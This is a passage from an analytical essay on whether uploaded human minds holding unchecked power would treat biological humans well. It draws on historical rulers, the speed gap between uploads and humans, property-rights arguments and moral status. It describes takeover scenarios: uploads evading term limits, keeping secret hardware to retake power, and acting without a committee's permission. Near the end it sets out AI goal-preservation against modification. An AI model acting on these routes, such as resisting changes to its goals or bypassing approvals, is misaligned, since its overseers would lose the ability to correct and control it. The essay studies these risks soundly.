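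Modern rulers leave more evidence, but it can be just as hard to interpret. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) describes how Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Turkey first won a reputation as a reformer who abolished the death penalty and strengthened free speech, and later imprisoned journalists and censored the media. Power may have changed him, or he may have had authoritarian tendencies from the start. He may also have stayed the same but no longer needed to please voters, judges and foreign governments. All three explanations fit the public record, and they would also fit the record of an upload that turned against us.

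### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a neurologist who had been Britain's foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that power can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They based it on a study of American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years. They listed 14 symptoms, nine of which overlap with those of recognized disorders such as narcissistic personality disorder. The other five include identifying oneself completely with the nation, using the royal "we", and being too sure of one's moral vision to consider cost or practicality. By their criteria, a leader has the syndrome if he or she shows at least three of the 14 symptoms, including one of those five, and developed them only after gaining power.

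Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, says that hubris syndrome tends to fade once a person loses power. If so, that would be good evidence that power caused it. But Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, knows of no study that has followed leaders systematically, and mentions anecdotes in which their lack of self-criticism persisted. Selten wants psychiatrists to take the syndrome seriously, yet admits that leaders who have it will not cooperate with an examination, so nobody has been able to test in the usual way whether two doctors would agree on the diagnosis.

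The definition counts a leader as a case only if the symptoms began after they took office, so the cases cannot show that office causes the symptoms. To show that, researchers would have to follow people of the same age and ambition who never gained power and see how many of them also became arrogant. People who diagnose dead or retired leaders also know which of the leaders' decisions ended in disaster, and it is easier to call a bold decision hubris if it failed.

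The most objective evidence comes from speeches. Selten cites studies in which leaders with the supposed syndrome used "we" more often relative to "I". These leaders may have been losing their sense of themselves as individuals, or just speaking for a government.

The leaders Owen and Davidson studied also all had to contend with parliaments or courts, so the syndrome is at most evidence about moderate power. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the two think that protections against the syndrome include humor, a willingness to be laughed at, and listening to advisers. An upload could have the original person's sense of humor, but it would be harder to preserve the people who dared to laugh at the upload.

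### Fear and need

Even the most absolute rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but an upload with copies of itself and its own hardware might not. This is the largest difference between historical rulers and uploads, and it could make predictions based on the historical record either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Rulers may have been cruel largely because they had good reason to be afraid. The criminologist Manuel Eisner found that about 15 percent of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 were murdered. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his 19 brothers strangled, as custom allowed, because any of them might have become the center of a revolt. During the next century the dynasty began to pass the throne to the eldest male relative and to confine the others instead of killing them, and such killings became rare. This was probably because the rule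 of succession had changed, rather than because the later sultans were kinder by nature.

Modern mass killing also follows danger. All but one of the 37 episodes Harff identified happened during or just after a war, revolution or collapse. A completely secure upload would have no such danger to fear, and on this reading it might treat people much better than past rulers did. But an upload still taking power would be much like a new dictator, with humans trying to shut it down and perhaps other uploads competing with it. It might also fear its own copies, since they would be as capable as it was and would know how it thought.

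But fear does not explain all the harm these rulers did. Kim found that revolutionary leaders remained dangerous after ten to twenty-five years in office, and that war did not account for the danger. Harff points out that the Khmer Rouge killed the Cham, a Muslim minority who posed no obvious threat to it. China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of rapid industrialization, caused a famine that killed between 15 and 55 million people, according to estimates Selten quotes. Mao was carrying out a plan, not trying to eliminate an enemy. He knew nothing about farming or metallurgy and had little need to listen to experts in either.

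The other reading is that rulers held back because they needed people. Kim points out that a ruler who orders a mass killing destroys part of the economy that funds the state, and that the troops may refuse. Disobedience by security forces helped bring down governments in Serbia in 2000 and in Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. In Harff's data, mass killing was more likely in countries that traded little with other countries, perhaps because their leaders had less to lose. On this reading, the historical record gives too much reason for hope, because it describes rulers who still had to keep most of their subjects alive and working.

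A ruler's need for people protects them only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, as soldiers and taxpayers sometimes can. Leopold needed the Congolese to collect his rubber, yet he had many of them worked to death.

The best cases for choosing between the two readings would be ones in which the powerful had little fear of the weak and no need for them. Settler colonies come closest. Many nineteenth-century settlers in Australia and the United States wanted land and had little use for the labor of the people living on it. Harff notes that ideologies justifying the destruction of indigenous peoples existed there alongside democratic institutions for the white majority. The people being displaced could not vote those governments out. They did resist, so the settlers always had some fear of them, but the settlers did not give back the land as that fear declined. Security made the settlers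 less violent mainly once they had what they wanted. An upload that wanted our land for its data centers, or our electricity to run them, would be in a similar position, and we would be less able to resist than the people the settlers displaced.

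## Rulers who gave up power

Some rulers have given up power they could have kept. They are the best historical evidence of restraint, because a ruler who treats people well may only be trying to stay in power, and that motive can't explain leaving for good. They also suggest that an upload might not need to stay benevolent for thousands of years. If it could be relied on to step down, it would only have to behave well until then.

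Many resignations are not what they seem, so we need to set the tests before looking at the cases. A ruler gave up power voluntarily only if:

1. they could have stayed, whether by law or by force;
2. they were not about to lose power anyway; and
3. they gave up real control as well as the title.

Rulers can fail the third test while appearing to retire. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos*, present a database of the people who ruled each independent country from 1875 to 2004, whatever their titles. Rafael Trujillo was out of office as president of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, but the database counts him as the country's ruler throughout. In Mexico, Plutarco Elías Calles dominated the government for six years after his term ended in 1928.

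### Eight cases

| Ruler | Could have stayed | Was secure | Gave up real control | Power given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnatus, 458 BC | For over five more months | Yes | Yes | Emergency command |
| Sulla, 79 BC | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Nearly absolute |
| Diocletian, AD 305 | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Nearly absolute |
| Charles V, 1555–56 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but to his family | Great, with some limits |
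| Washington, 1783 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Command of an army |
| Washington, 1797 | Very probably | Yes | Yes | Limited by a constitution |
| Juan Carlos I, 1976–78 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Most of a dictator's powers |
| Mandela, 1999 | For five more years | Yes | Yes | Limited by a constitution |

Sulla comes closest to giving up unchecked power. He took Rome by force and became dictator in 82 BC with no limit on his term. Appian writes in *Civil Wars* that Sulla resigned about three years later, under no pressure and still in good health. He dismissed his bodyguard, walked to the Forum with a few friends, and offered to explain what he had done to anyone who asked. Appian was amazed that Sulla was not afraid after killing or banishing 90 senators and 2,600 members of the class below them. One day a boy followed him home shouting abuse. Sulla put up with it, but said that the boy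 would stop the next man with such power from giving it up. Appian wrote about two centuries later, and the remark fits Julius Caesar so neatly that somebody probably invented it.

Sulla still had more power than an ordinary citizen after he resigned. Appian writes that he had given land and money to 120,000 of his veterans, who needed him safe because they feared punishment for what they had done under him. Plutarch reports that the day before he died, Sulla had a local official strangled over an unpaid debt. His case shows that a person can give up enormous power without being benevolent.

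Appian thought Sulla unusual because earlier kings who abdicated had handed power to their sons. Charles V also passed power to his family. He was 55 and crippled by gout when he began to divide his lands between his son Philip and his brother Ferdinand, and he kept sending advice from his retirement beside a Spanish monastery. He had suffered military defeats, but nobody was about to depose him.

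It is harder to tell whether Diocletian gave up power willingly. *Lactantius and Constantine* (Barnes, 2012) dates his abdication, and that of his co-emperor Maximian, to 1 May 305. Diocletian had been seriously ill, and a Christian writer of the time claims that his deputy Galerius threatened him with civil war until he wept and gave in. That writer hated Diocletian for persecuting Christians and had a motive to make him look weak. Three years after abdicating, Diocletian reportedly refused an invitation to return to power, whereas Maximian was trying to regain it within two years.

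The story of Cincinnatus may be mostly legend. *How Cincinnatus Saved a Roman Army* (Davis, 1913) translates the historian Livy's version, in which the Senate's envoys find Cincinnatus working on his small farm and make him dictator for six months. He rescues a besieged army and resigns on the sixteenth day. Livy wrote more than four hundred years after these events, and Davis warns that Livy often repeats myths. Even if the story is true, Cincinnatus had told his soldiers to bring food for five days, so his army could not have controlled Rome by force for long.

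George Washington resigned his command in December 1783, when most of his soldiers had already gone home. Earlier that year he had talked unpaid officers out of defying Congress, and nobody knows whether they would have helped him seize power. In 1797 he left the presidency, although he could almost certainly have won a third term. Nelson Mandela left after one term, although South Africa's constitution allowed two. Both men passed all three tests, but legislatures and courts had limited their power throughout.

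Juan Carlos I inherited most of Francisco Franco's powers in Spain in 1975 and supported reforms that left him a ceremonial king. He may have sincerely wanted democracy. But he had also seen his brother-in-law lose the throne of Greece, and he might have lost his own if he had tried to rule as Franco had.

We remember these people partly because what they did was unusual, so their stories cannot tell us how common such restraint is.

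### Presidents who reach their term limits

Term limits provide a larger sample, since they force a decision on every president who serves long enough. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's permitted time ran out. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, or about one for every four occasions. Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded:

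| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get the courts to reinterpret it | 6 | 5 |
| Rule through a chosen successor | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Versteeg and colleagues find that, outside the strongest democracies, about half of the leaders who reached the end of their term tried to stay in office. McKie's *Comparative Continuismo*, which covers 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia, finds that 30 percent tried to stay and the rest stepped down.

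However, many of the rulers who left may have had little choice. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but hadn't tried because he knew he would fail. In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba's side drafted an amendment to let him stay, but he dropped it the day before it was due in parliament, when he saw that he might lose. Versteeg and colleagues find that popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts to stay in power, and that only one court, in Colombia, stopped one. Neither the public nor the courts could stop an upload with unchecked power.

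Presidents have also weakened or removed term limits. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) counts 30 of 54 African countries without functioning limits, because they never had them or because a president or a coup removed them.

The Archigos database covers dictators as well as elected leaders. Of its 3,025 periods in office, 65 percent ended according to the country's own rules, and 8 percent ended because the leader died or became too ill to continue. Another 19 percent ended irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations. But leaving by the rules includes losing an election and reaching a term limit as well as retiring by choice, so the proportion who gave up power voluntarily must be well below 65 percent. We can't tell from these totals how far below.

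### Why leaving can be dangerous

Rulers often have good reason to fear leaving office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) used data from 1919 to 2003 to track what happened to leaders in the year after they lost office. Of those who left by the rules, 92 percent suffered no punishment. Of those removed irregularly, only 20 percent escaped punishment, while 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison, and 18 percent lost their lives.

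A dictator can't conclude from this that resigning would be 92 percent safe. Most of the leaders who left by the rules had probably done little that anyone wanted to avenge. Suppose instead that a dictator thinks he has a 30 percent chance of punishment if he resigns. If he stays, he has a 5 percent chance each year of being overthrown, and four out of five overthrown rulers suffer for it, so his risk is 4 percent a year. If he stays one more year and then resigns, his total risk is

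0.04 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.325

One more year in power therefore adds less than 3 percentage points to his risk. He can make the same calculation next year and the year after, until somebody overthrows him or he dies in office.

Fear of punishment can also make a ruler more dangerous while he stays in power. Goemans argues that leaders who expect to be removed violently may start wars to prevent it, since they have little to lose. He gives the example of Idi Amin of Uganda, whose soldiers pursued army rebels into Tanzania in 1978 and started a war.

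*The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010) argues that presidents are more likely to overstay where corruption makes the office profitable and where they are less likely to keep their money and immunity after leaving. It also notes that Fidel Castro reacted angrily to the 1998 arrest of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, possibly because he was worried about his own future. Baturo's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits* includes concern about future status among the reasons presidents stay.

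### Age and fatigue

Charles V was ill when he gave up power, Diocletian had been ill, and Mandela was 80. An old ruler who resigns gives up only the few years he has left, while an upload that didn't age might be giving up power forever. Old age would also never force the upload to leave.

Fatigue might still lead an upload to give up power. Appian thought Sulla had grown tired of war, politics and power, and had come to love country life. A fast upload could reach that point very soon by our clocks. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, Sulla's three years as dictator would take about 26 hours, and Diocletian's twenty-year reign would take just over a week.

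A tired upload could restore a copy of itself from the morning it took office, when it was rested and eager to govern. If it wanted to retire, it would have no reason to do this. The danger is an upload that is exhausted but believes nobody else can do the job, as people who have held a job for a long time often do.

Speed would also make ordinary term limits nearly useless. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience a four-year term as 4,000 years. To limit it to four years of its own time, we would have to replace it every 35 hours, which is too little time to hold an election. Versteeg and colleagues observe that presidents find term limits hard to ignore openly because anyone can count the years and see when the time is up. With uploads, people could disagree about what to count. A ruler restored from a copy made on its first day in office could claim that it had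 not yet served, much as some presidents have claimed that their terms under an earlier constitution didn't count.

A long life might make it easier for an upload to accept a term limit that lets it return to power after some time away. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey this kind of limit. An upload could pause itself and experience no wait, but it would need to trust whoever ruled in the meantime to switch it back on.

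### Reputation and the expectations of others

Romans retold the story of Cincinnatus for centuries, and Washington's admirers compared him to Cincinnatus. A ruler who wants to be remembered, as they were, for giving up power has a reason to resign even if no one can force him out. That reason might be even stronger for an upload, which could expect to hear what later generations thought of it. But an upload might settle for forced praise, or for praise from its own copies.

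People sometimes urge rulers to stay. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions to let Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9 percent of voters approved the change. Kagame accepted, though he said he did not think the country needed "an eternal leader". Rwanda has so little opposition that it is hard to know how many of the signatures were sincere. An upload that asked its subjects whether to resign would have the same difficulty, because people who were afraid of it would ask it to stay.

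The expectation that leaders will leave is strongest when other people will enforce it. Leonid Kuchma, who left Ukraine's presidency in 2005, said he had ruled out a third term because he did not want to make his country a pariah. American presidents followed Washington's two-term custom until 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term and won. The country then wrote the limit into its constitution. If nobody could enforce a limit on an upload, it would last only as long as the upload respected it. Institutions that could bind an upload would have to be in place before it gained unchecked power.

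### A successor it could trust

Rulers find it easier to leave when they trust their successors. Charles V, for example, could hand power to a grown son and an experienced brother. An upload could appoint a copy of itself, which would know its plans and want the same things. But the same mind would still be in charge, so this would fail the third test, as Trujillo's retirement did.

Human rulers who try to keep influence through a chosen successor often fail because successors have ambitions of their own. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola picked João Lourenço to follow him in 2017, and within two months of taking office Lourenço had dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company. An uploaded ruler's copy would probably be more loyal at first. But if the original was unwilling to give up power, the copy would be too, and it might refuse to hand power back.

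Even a kind upload might find it hard to choose a successor. Mortal rulers eventually have to accept an imperfect one because they will die, but an upload could reject every candidate for thousands of years, perhaps correctly judging each one less able than itself.

### Whether an upload could leave safely

The best reason to expect uploads to give up power more readily than human rulers is that they might have less to fear afterwards. Nobody could take revenge by killing an upload that had hidden backups around the world. In the calculation above, if the risk from resigning fell from 30 percent to nearly zero, fear would no longer be a reason for the dictator to stay in power. Sulla's case gives this some support, since he could walk around Rome without guards partly because his veterans would have avenged him.

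An upload that enjoyed power, or believed the world needed it in charge, could still want to remain even if it could step down safely.

An upload might also find it hard to stay safe without keeping real control. Its backups need computers, so if it handed over every computer, the new owners could delete it or run it in a simulated prison at 1,000 times human speed, where it would experience a week of our time as 19 years. An upload that kept enough secret hardware to rule this out might also have enough to take power back. Human rulers can sometimes find shelter with a foreign government, but an upload that ruled the whole world would have left no independent government to shelter it.

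An upload would therefore find it easiest to give up power early, while other people were still powerful enough to protect it and before it had made many enemies. That would be very early by our standards, because an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience the sixteen days that Cincinnatus held office as about 44 years.

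## How much minds running thousands of times faster would care about biological humans

An upload could rule kindly, even for a short time, only if it cared about people it could hardly talk to. Suppose it runs at 1,000 times human speed and asks a friend a question. If the friend takes a minute to answer, the upload waits almost 17 subjective hours. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the words of the answer arrive nearly seven subjective minutes apart. If they talk every Sunday, the upload lives through 19 years between calls, and over a decade of these calls it lives through 10,000 years.

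Writing would be easier. If the friend took twelve hours to answer a message, the upload would wait 500 subjective days, roughly as long as an eighteenth-century merchant in London might have waited for a reply from India. People kept up friendships at that pace, but both friends aged equally between letters, whereas the upload could become a different person in half a day of its friend's life.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks uploads would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. In an interview, Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, he reasons that an economy run by uploads would double about every month, and that skills would go out of date about as quickly. An upload would therefore want to fit a whole career into a month, which would require about that speed. Much faster uploads would notice a delay whenever they talked to someone across their own city.

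### How regard could weaken

A fast upload would probably make its new friends among minds that could keep up with it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) imagines two uploads who fall in love and then have to work at 100 and 10,000 times human speed. They can no longer talk normally, so the faster one runs a fast copy of the other for company. An upload with a biological wife could do the same if it had a scan of her, and it might still think of itself as a devoted husband centuries after it stopped paying attention to the biological woman.

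Uploads and biological humans would not meet at work either. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson predicts that uploads would soon be better than people at nearly every job and that all biological humans would have to retire. We would then no longer be useful to uploads, and we would lose one of the main ways strangers get to know each other.

Uploads and biological humans would have less and less in common. *Replication Ethics* (2017) suggests that we may have reason to favor our contemporaries over our descendants, because we can expect to share more memories and attitudes with our contemporaries. In one calendar year, an upload running a thousand times faster than its old friends would live through about a thousand years, roughly the time since the Norman Conquest.

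Fast uploads might also come to see biological humans as scenery. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of the same name, Hanson says a fast upload would live in a world of "granite and rock", where almost nothing around it seems to change. He compares the slowest uploads to ghosts in stories, who know little, dwell on the past and can hardly affect anything.

A little evidence suggests that slowness by itself makes people less likable. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed 51 students videos of people walking along a busy sidewalk at about 1, 3 or 5 miles an hour. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated slow walkers 4.22 on average for good traits such as warmth and rationality, compared with 4.89 for walkers at normal speed. For bad traits such as irritability, the averages were 4.67 and 4.34. A second study with 96 students found the same pattern. But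 the students were only rating strangers, and slow walkers stand out from a crowd, whereas an upload would know that all biological people are slow. The students also thought slow walkers could feel pain at least as well as anyone else, which probably affects how we treat someone more than likability does.

Impatience may be a greater danger, because it could affect even a kind upload. Suppose an upload running a thousand times faster than a human thinks it has found a cure for a disease and asks a committee for permission to test it. If the committee takes a week, the upload experiences a wait of 19 years. Concern for the patients would tempt it to go ahead without permission.

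### What could sustain it

Uploads would remember being human, but those memories would make up a shrinking share of their lives. For someone scanned at 40 and run a thousand times faster, they would cover only 4 percent of the upload's life after one year of outside time, and 0.4 percent after ten. Nobody knows whether a mind could keep its early memories vivid for that long, though an upload could consult a saved version of itself. Hanson expects uploads to feel perhaps "nostalgia and gratitude" toward biological humans, but little respect, much as we feel about our ancestors. He adds that they may feel less gratitude if people first try to stop them from existing.

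Living relatives would give an upload a more specific reason to care. If its daughter was ten when it was switched on and it ran a thousand times faster than she did, she would turn twenty 10,000 subjective years later. An upload that still loved her would want to protect the society she lived in. But it might protect only her, since people who dote on their own families can be indifferent to everyone else's.

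A fast upload could keep in touch with biological humans at little cost by running a slow copy of itself. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so a copy at human speed would cost a thousandth as much as an original running a thousand times faster. The copy could attend a daughter's wedding and report back. But after ten years the copy would have ten years of new experience and the original 10,000, and the original might regard the copy as just another slow person. The original could instead slow down for an evening, but each hour at dinner would take it away from its fast colleagues for about 42 days of their time.

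Generosity might cost a rich upload almost nothing. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* estimates that fortunes would have to grow about 70,000-fold before their owners could afford to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If wealth doubled every month, this would take just over 16 months. But Hanson expects competition to push most uploads' wages down to what it costs to run them, so most would not be rich. The rich also don't always give when they can easily afford to. In 2024 the wealthy countries on the OECD's aid committee gave 0.33 percent of their national income in foreign aid, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7 percent.

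### Hanson's retiree argument

Hanson thinks biological humans would be fairly safe even if uploads felt little affection for them. Humans would own nearly all the capital when uploads first appeared. If the economy doubled every month, that capital would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so anyone who owned a reasonable share could live very well without working. Humans who owned nothing would starve unless someone had arranged to insure them or share with them.

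Uploads could take this wealth by force. But Hanson points out that we could also kill our retirees and take their savings. We don't, partly because we are fond of some of them, and partly because doing so would threaten institutions we share with them. If uploads kept their own savings under the same laws, robbing us would put those savings at risk.

Hanson expects uploads to retire too. He thinks that after about a subjective century, an upload would become too set in its ways for new work and would retire at a slower speed that it can afford. Slate Star Codex points out that retired uploads, like biological people, would be slow and live on investments, so they might use their political influence to protect slow, rich people in general, including us.

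Hanson (1994) had already made the point with a different example in *If Uploads Come First*. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but then the blond people might be next, and nobody knows where it would end. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias), he compares living among far more capable minds to choosing a country to retire in. We would want to know whether the country protected us from theft, and care much less about its citizens' values.

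Assadi makes a similar argument about AI in *The case for AI property rights*. The property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop investing. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *48*, Assadi adds that Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. Russia was also in a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

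*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also proposes giving AI legal rights to prevent conflict. Assadi notes that the proposal relies on AI wanting to buy human labor. Hanson's argument would protect people who had nothing to sell.

### Objections to the argument

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls Hanson's picture too optimistic and predicts that such clever uploads would find a way to take all of our investment income, after which we would die out unless they chose to support us. The essay doesn't explain how, but they would not need to break the law. They could raise the price of things only they could supply, tax the land biological people owned, or sell us investments we couldn't evaluate. They would also have far more time to draft a contract than we would have to read it. Uploads could do all of this without weakening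 their own property rights, so fear of setting a precedent would not stop them.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, raised another problem. The powerful could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, and everyone who still did useful work would feel safe. Assadi replied that AI systems will keep improving, so each of them must expect to become useless one day. Uploads who planned to retire would have the same worry. But uploads could instead agree to rob only biological people, and they wouldn't have to fear that rule because no upload will ever become biological.

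Even people who expect to grow old have sometimes killed the old. STUMP's *Retirement Crisis Solution* (2020) cites the anthropologist Jared Diamond on a people in Papua New Guinea whose sons had a duty to strangle their widowed mothers, and on the Chukchi of the Arctic, who encouraged old people to kill themselves. These societies had no banks or pension funds for the killings to damage, so they don't refute Hanson, but they do suggest that his argument depends mostly on such institutions.

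Assadi accepts that Hanson's argument fails if one agent can manage without everyone else, or if many agents can coordinate so well that they act as one. Property rights help agents get along with one another, so a single agent has no use for them. An upload with unchecked power would be such an agent, as would a superorganism made of its copies. The argument therefore applies to a society in which uploads check one another, and gives no reason to expect good treatment from an upload that has escaped those checks.

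The speed gap could also weaken shared institutions. Hanson wrote in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and he recommended that uploads live and work among ordinary people. But he also expects fast and slow minds to live in very different worlds and form a class hierarchy based on speed. Assadi's clearest example of one group taking everything from another and benefiting from it is the British colonization of Tasmania. Rising seas had isolated the Tasmanians for about 12,000 years, and they shared no legal system with the settlers, who killed many of them in a war and deported the survivors. A society running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 12,000 years of history separate from ours in 12 calendar years.

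Hanson's forecast covers only the era of uploads, which he expects to last a year or two of outside time before something else replaces it. He tells people to worry less about how uploads would treat them than about what would come next.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees with Hanson about who would be in charge. In a 2016 Econlib post, he predicts that biological humans would breed uploads for docility, threaten them with pain and stay in control. If he is right, uploads would have no power to abuse. But if humans ever lost control, the uploads they had tortured would have power over them.

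### Evidence from distant people and animals

Nobody has been able to study how fast minds treat slow ones, but psychologists have studied how people treat others who are distant from them in other ways.

Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, asked 310 students to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from the dearest to a mere acquaintance. The students then chose between money for themselves and $75 for someone at a given place on the list. The amount they would give up fitted a simple formula:

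amount given up = *V* ÷ (1 + *kN*)

Here *N* is the other person's place on the list, *V* is roughly what the student would give up for someone as close as possible, and *k* is about 0.05. The formula gives 80 percent of *V* for the fifth person and 17 percent for the hundredth. If a speed gap turned an upload's close friends into acquaintances, the upload might become about a fifth as generous to them. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the experiment measured how concern varies with closeness at one moment, so we can't infer from it whether centuries of slow conversation would make someone less close.

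We may also care less about people we know only through reports. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then asked them to donate to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions gave $1.14. A fast upload could learn about us mostly from statistics, because it could read reports on all of us in the time it takes to meet one person.

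Future people are a closer analogy, since they can't repay or punish us. In *Cooperating with the Future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise the next group got nothing. About two-thirds of people took a sustainable share, but a greedy minority still emptied nearly all the pools within a few generations. When each group voted and everyone received the median amount, the pools lasted. Most people showed some concern for strangers who could do nothing for them, but that concern protected the strangers only when the majority could restrain the rest. The stakes were small, and considerate people gave up at most half of what they could have taken.

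The treatment of animals is the most worrying comparison. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and most people who eat meat don't hate animals. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave 108 people either dried beef or nuts, then asked about their moral concern for animals. Those who had eaten beef felt obliged to show concern for fewer animals, and thought a cow deserved less concern, than those who had eaten nuts. Uploads wouldn't want to eat us, but they might want our land and electricity, and the experiment suggests that using something can make it seem to matter less.

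Such attitudes may depend a lot on upbringing. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked children aged five to nine and adults whom to save in an emergency. Most of the children would save ten pigs rather than one person, while almost all the adults would save one person rather than 100 pigs. If adults learn to rank humans so far above animals, uploads might learn to rank themselves above us. The comparison is limited, though, because uploads would once have been human, and humans, unlike pigs, can explain what they want and go to court.

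People also differ in how widely their concern extends. Jaeger and Wilks (2023) asked 836 people in four countries how much moral concern various humans, animals and other things deserved. The answers depended about as much on who was judging as on what they were judging. Someone who already cares about strangers and animals might therefore be safer to upload than someone devoted only to family and friends, if that concern survived the change in speed.

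### Whether a faster mind would count for more

An upload could also neglect us on principle, if it concluded that it mattered more than we did.

Philosophers disagree about whether any mind could have a higher moral status than an ordinary person, meaning that its interests would count for more than equal interests of ours. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argues that status depends on a threshold. On his view, anyone who can reason about what to do and answer for it is a person, and all persons have the same basic rights, however clever they are. Nicholas Agar (2013) thinks higher status is possible. Most of us believe that stones have no moral status, mice have some and people have more, and Agar sees no reason for the scale to end with us. We think we may harm mice in medical research that benefits people, so minds above us might be entitled to harm us for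 their own benefit. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create such minds.

In *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013), Thomas Douglas rejects Buchanan's defense but does not share Agar's conclusion. He argues that even if ordinary people lost some protection from harm, the enhanced minds would gain some, so protection need not be worse distributed overall. This offers little reassurance to ordinary people, who would still be less protected than before.

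Speed alone doesn't seem to raise anyone's moral status. If someone slowed a fast upload to our speed, it would keep the same memories, abilities and conscience, and surely the same right to life. Agar's argument would apply only if the upload had also become a different kind of mind, though 10,000 years of learning might be enough for that.

A fast mind could still have larger moral claims because more happens to it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than we do from the same resources. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that faster processing could give digital minds many more experiences in the same time. Suppose a biological person and an upload running a thousand times faster both have a toothache for an hour. The upload suffers for about 42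 subjective days, so if we can treat only one of them, it seems we should treat the upload. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend the principle behind this judgment in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), arguing that where the length of an experience matters morally, we should measure its subjective length.

Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that no known account of subjective duration makes it plausible that welfare depends on how long an experience feels. Some experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* doubted that anyone can compare welfare across very different minds. The comparison looks easier for uploads than for other digital minds, because the same upload could live through an identical afternoon at high or low speed and would remember it as equally long.

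But speed does not make an upload a more efficient use of resources. If running it 1,000 times as fast takes 1,000 times the resources, each subjective hour takes the same amount as before. Its claim on resources would be stronger than ours only if an hour of its life took fewer resources than an hour of ours. This could be true of uploads at any speed if their hardware needed few enough resources.

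In that case, an upload that wanted as much well-being in the world as possible might think it wrong to use land and energy to support biological people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. By the upload's standard, this would be almost as good as digital minds taking everything, and if the world were vastly richer, people could still live better than they do today.

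Some people already accept reasoning that would make biological humans expendable. When Caplan asked Hanson to rate possible futures from 0 to 10, Hanson gave a 5 to reaching the era of uploads and a 4.9 to the same future if biological humans died out a year later. Caplan was appalled and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson replied in the comments that losing 0.1 is a huge harm if the future is hugely valuable. But an upload that used the same scale could let all biological humans die in exchange for anything that made the rest of the future 3 percent better.

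## Whether uploads that can edit their motives would keep their values

An upload that cared about biological people when it was switched on would have some protection against losing that concern, because it would still care about them when it decided what to change in its own mind. AI researchers often illustrate this with Gandhi. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows that people would if he took it. He might be glad afterwards if he took it, but he has to decide with the values he has now.

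Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any advanced AI would protect its goals in this way unless its designers prevented it. Omohundro set out the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture on the paper:

1. When an agent changes its own software, it affects everything it will do from then on.
2. It judges the possible futures by the goals it has now.
3. If it gave itself different goals, it would do less for its present ones and might even work against them. A book lover who let an arsonist change its goals might start burning books.
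4. It therefore keeps its goals, though it gladly makes changes that help it pursue them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more basic than survival for software agents. An agent that can copy itself need not care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something keeps pursuing its goals.

The argument applies to bad values as well as good ones. A cruel upload would refuse a pill that made it kind, and a mostly decent one that despised foreigners might see no reason to stop.

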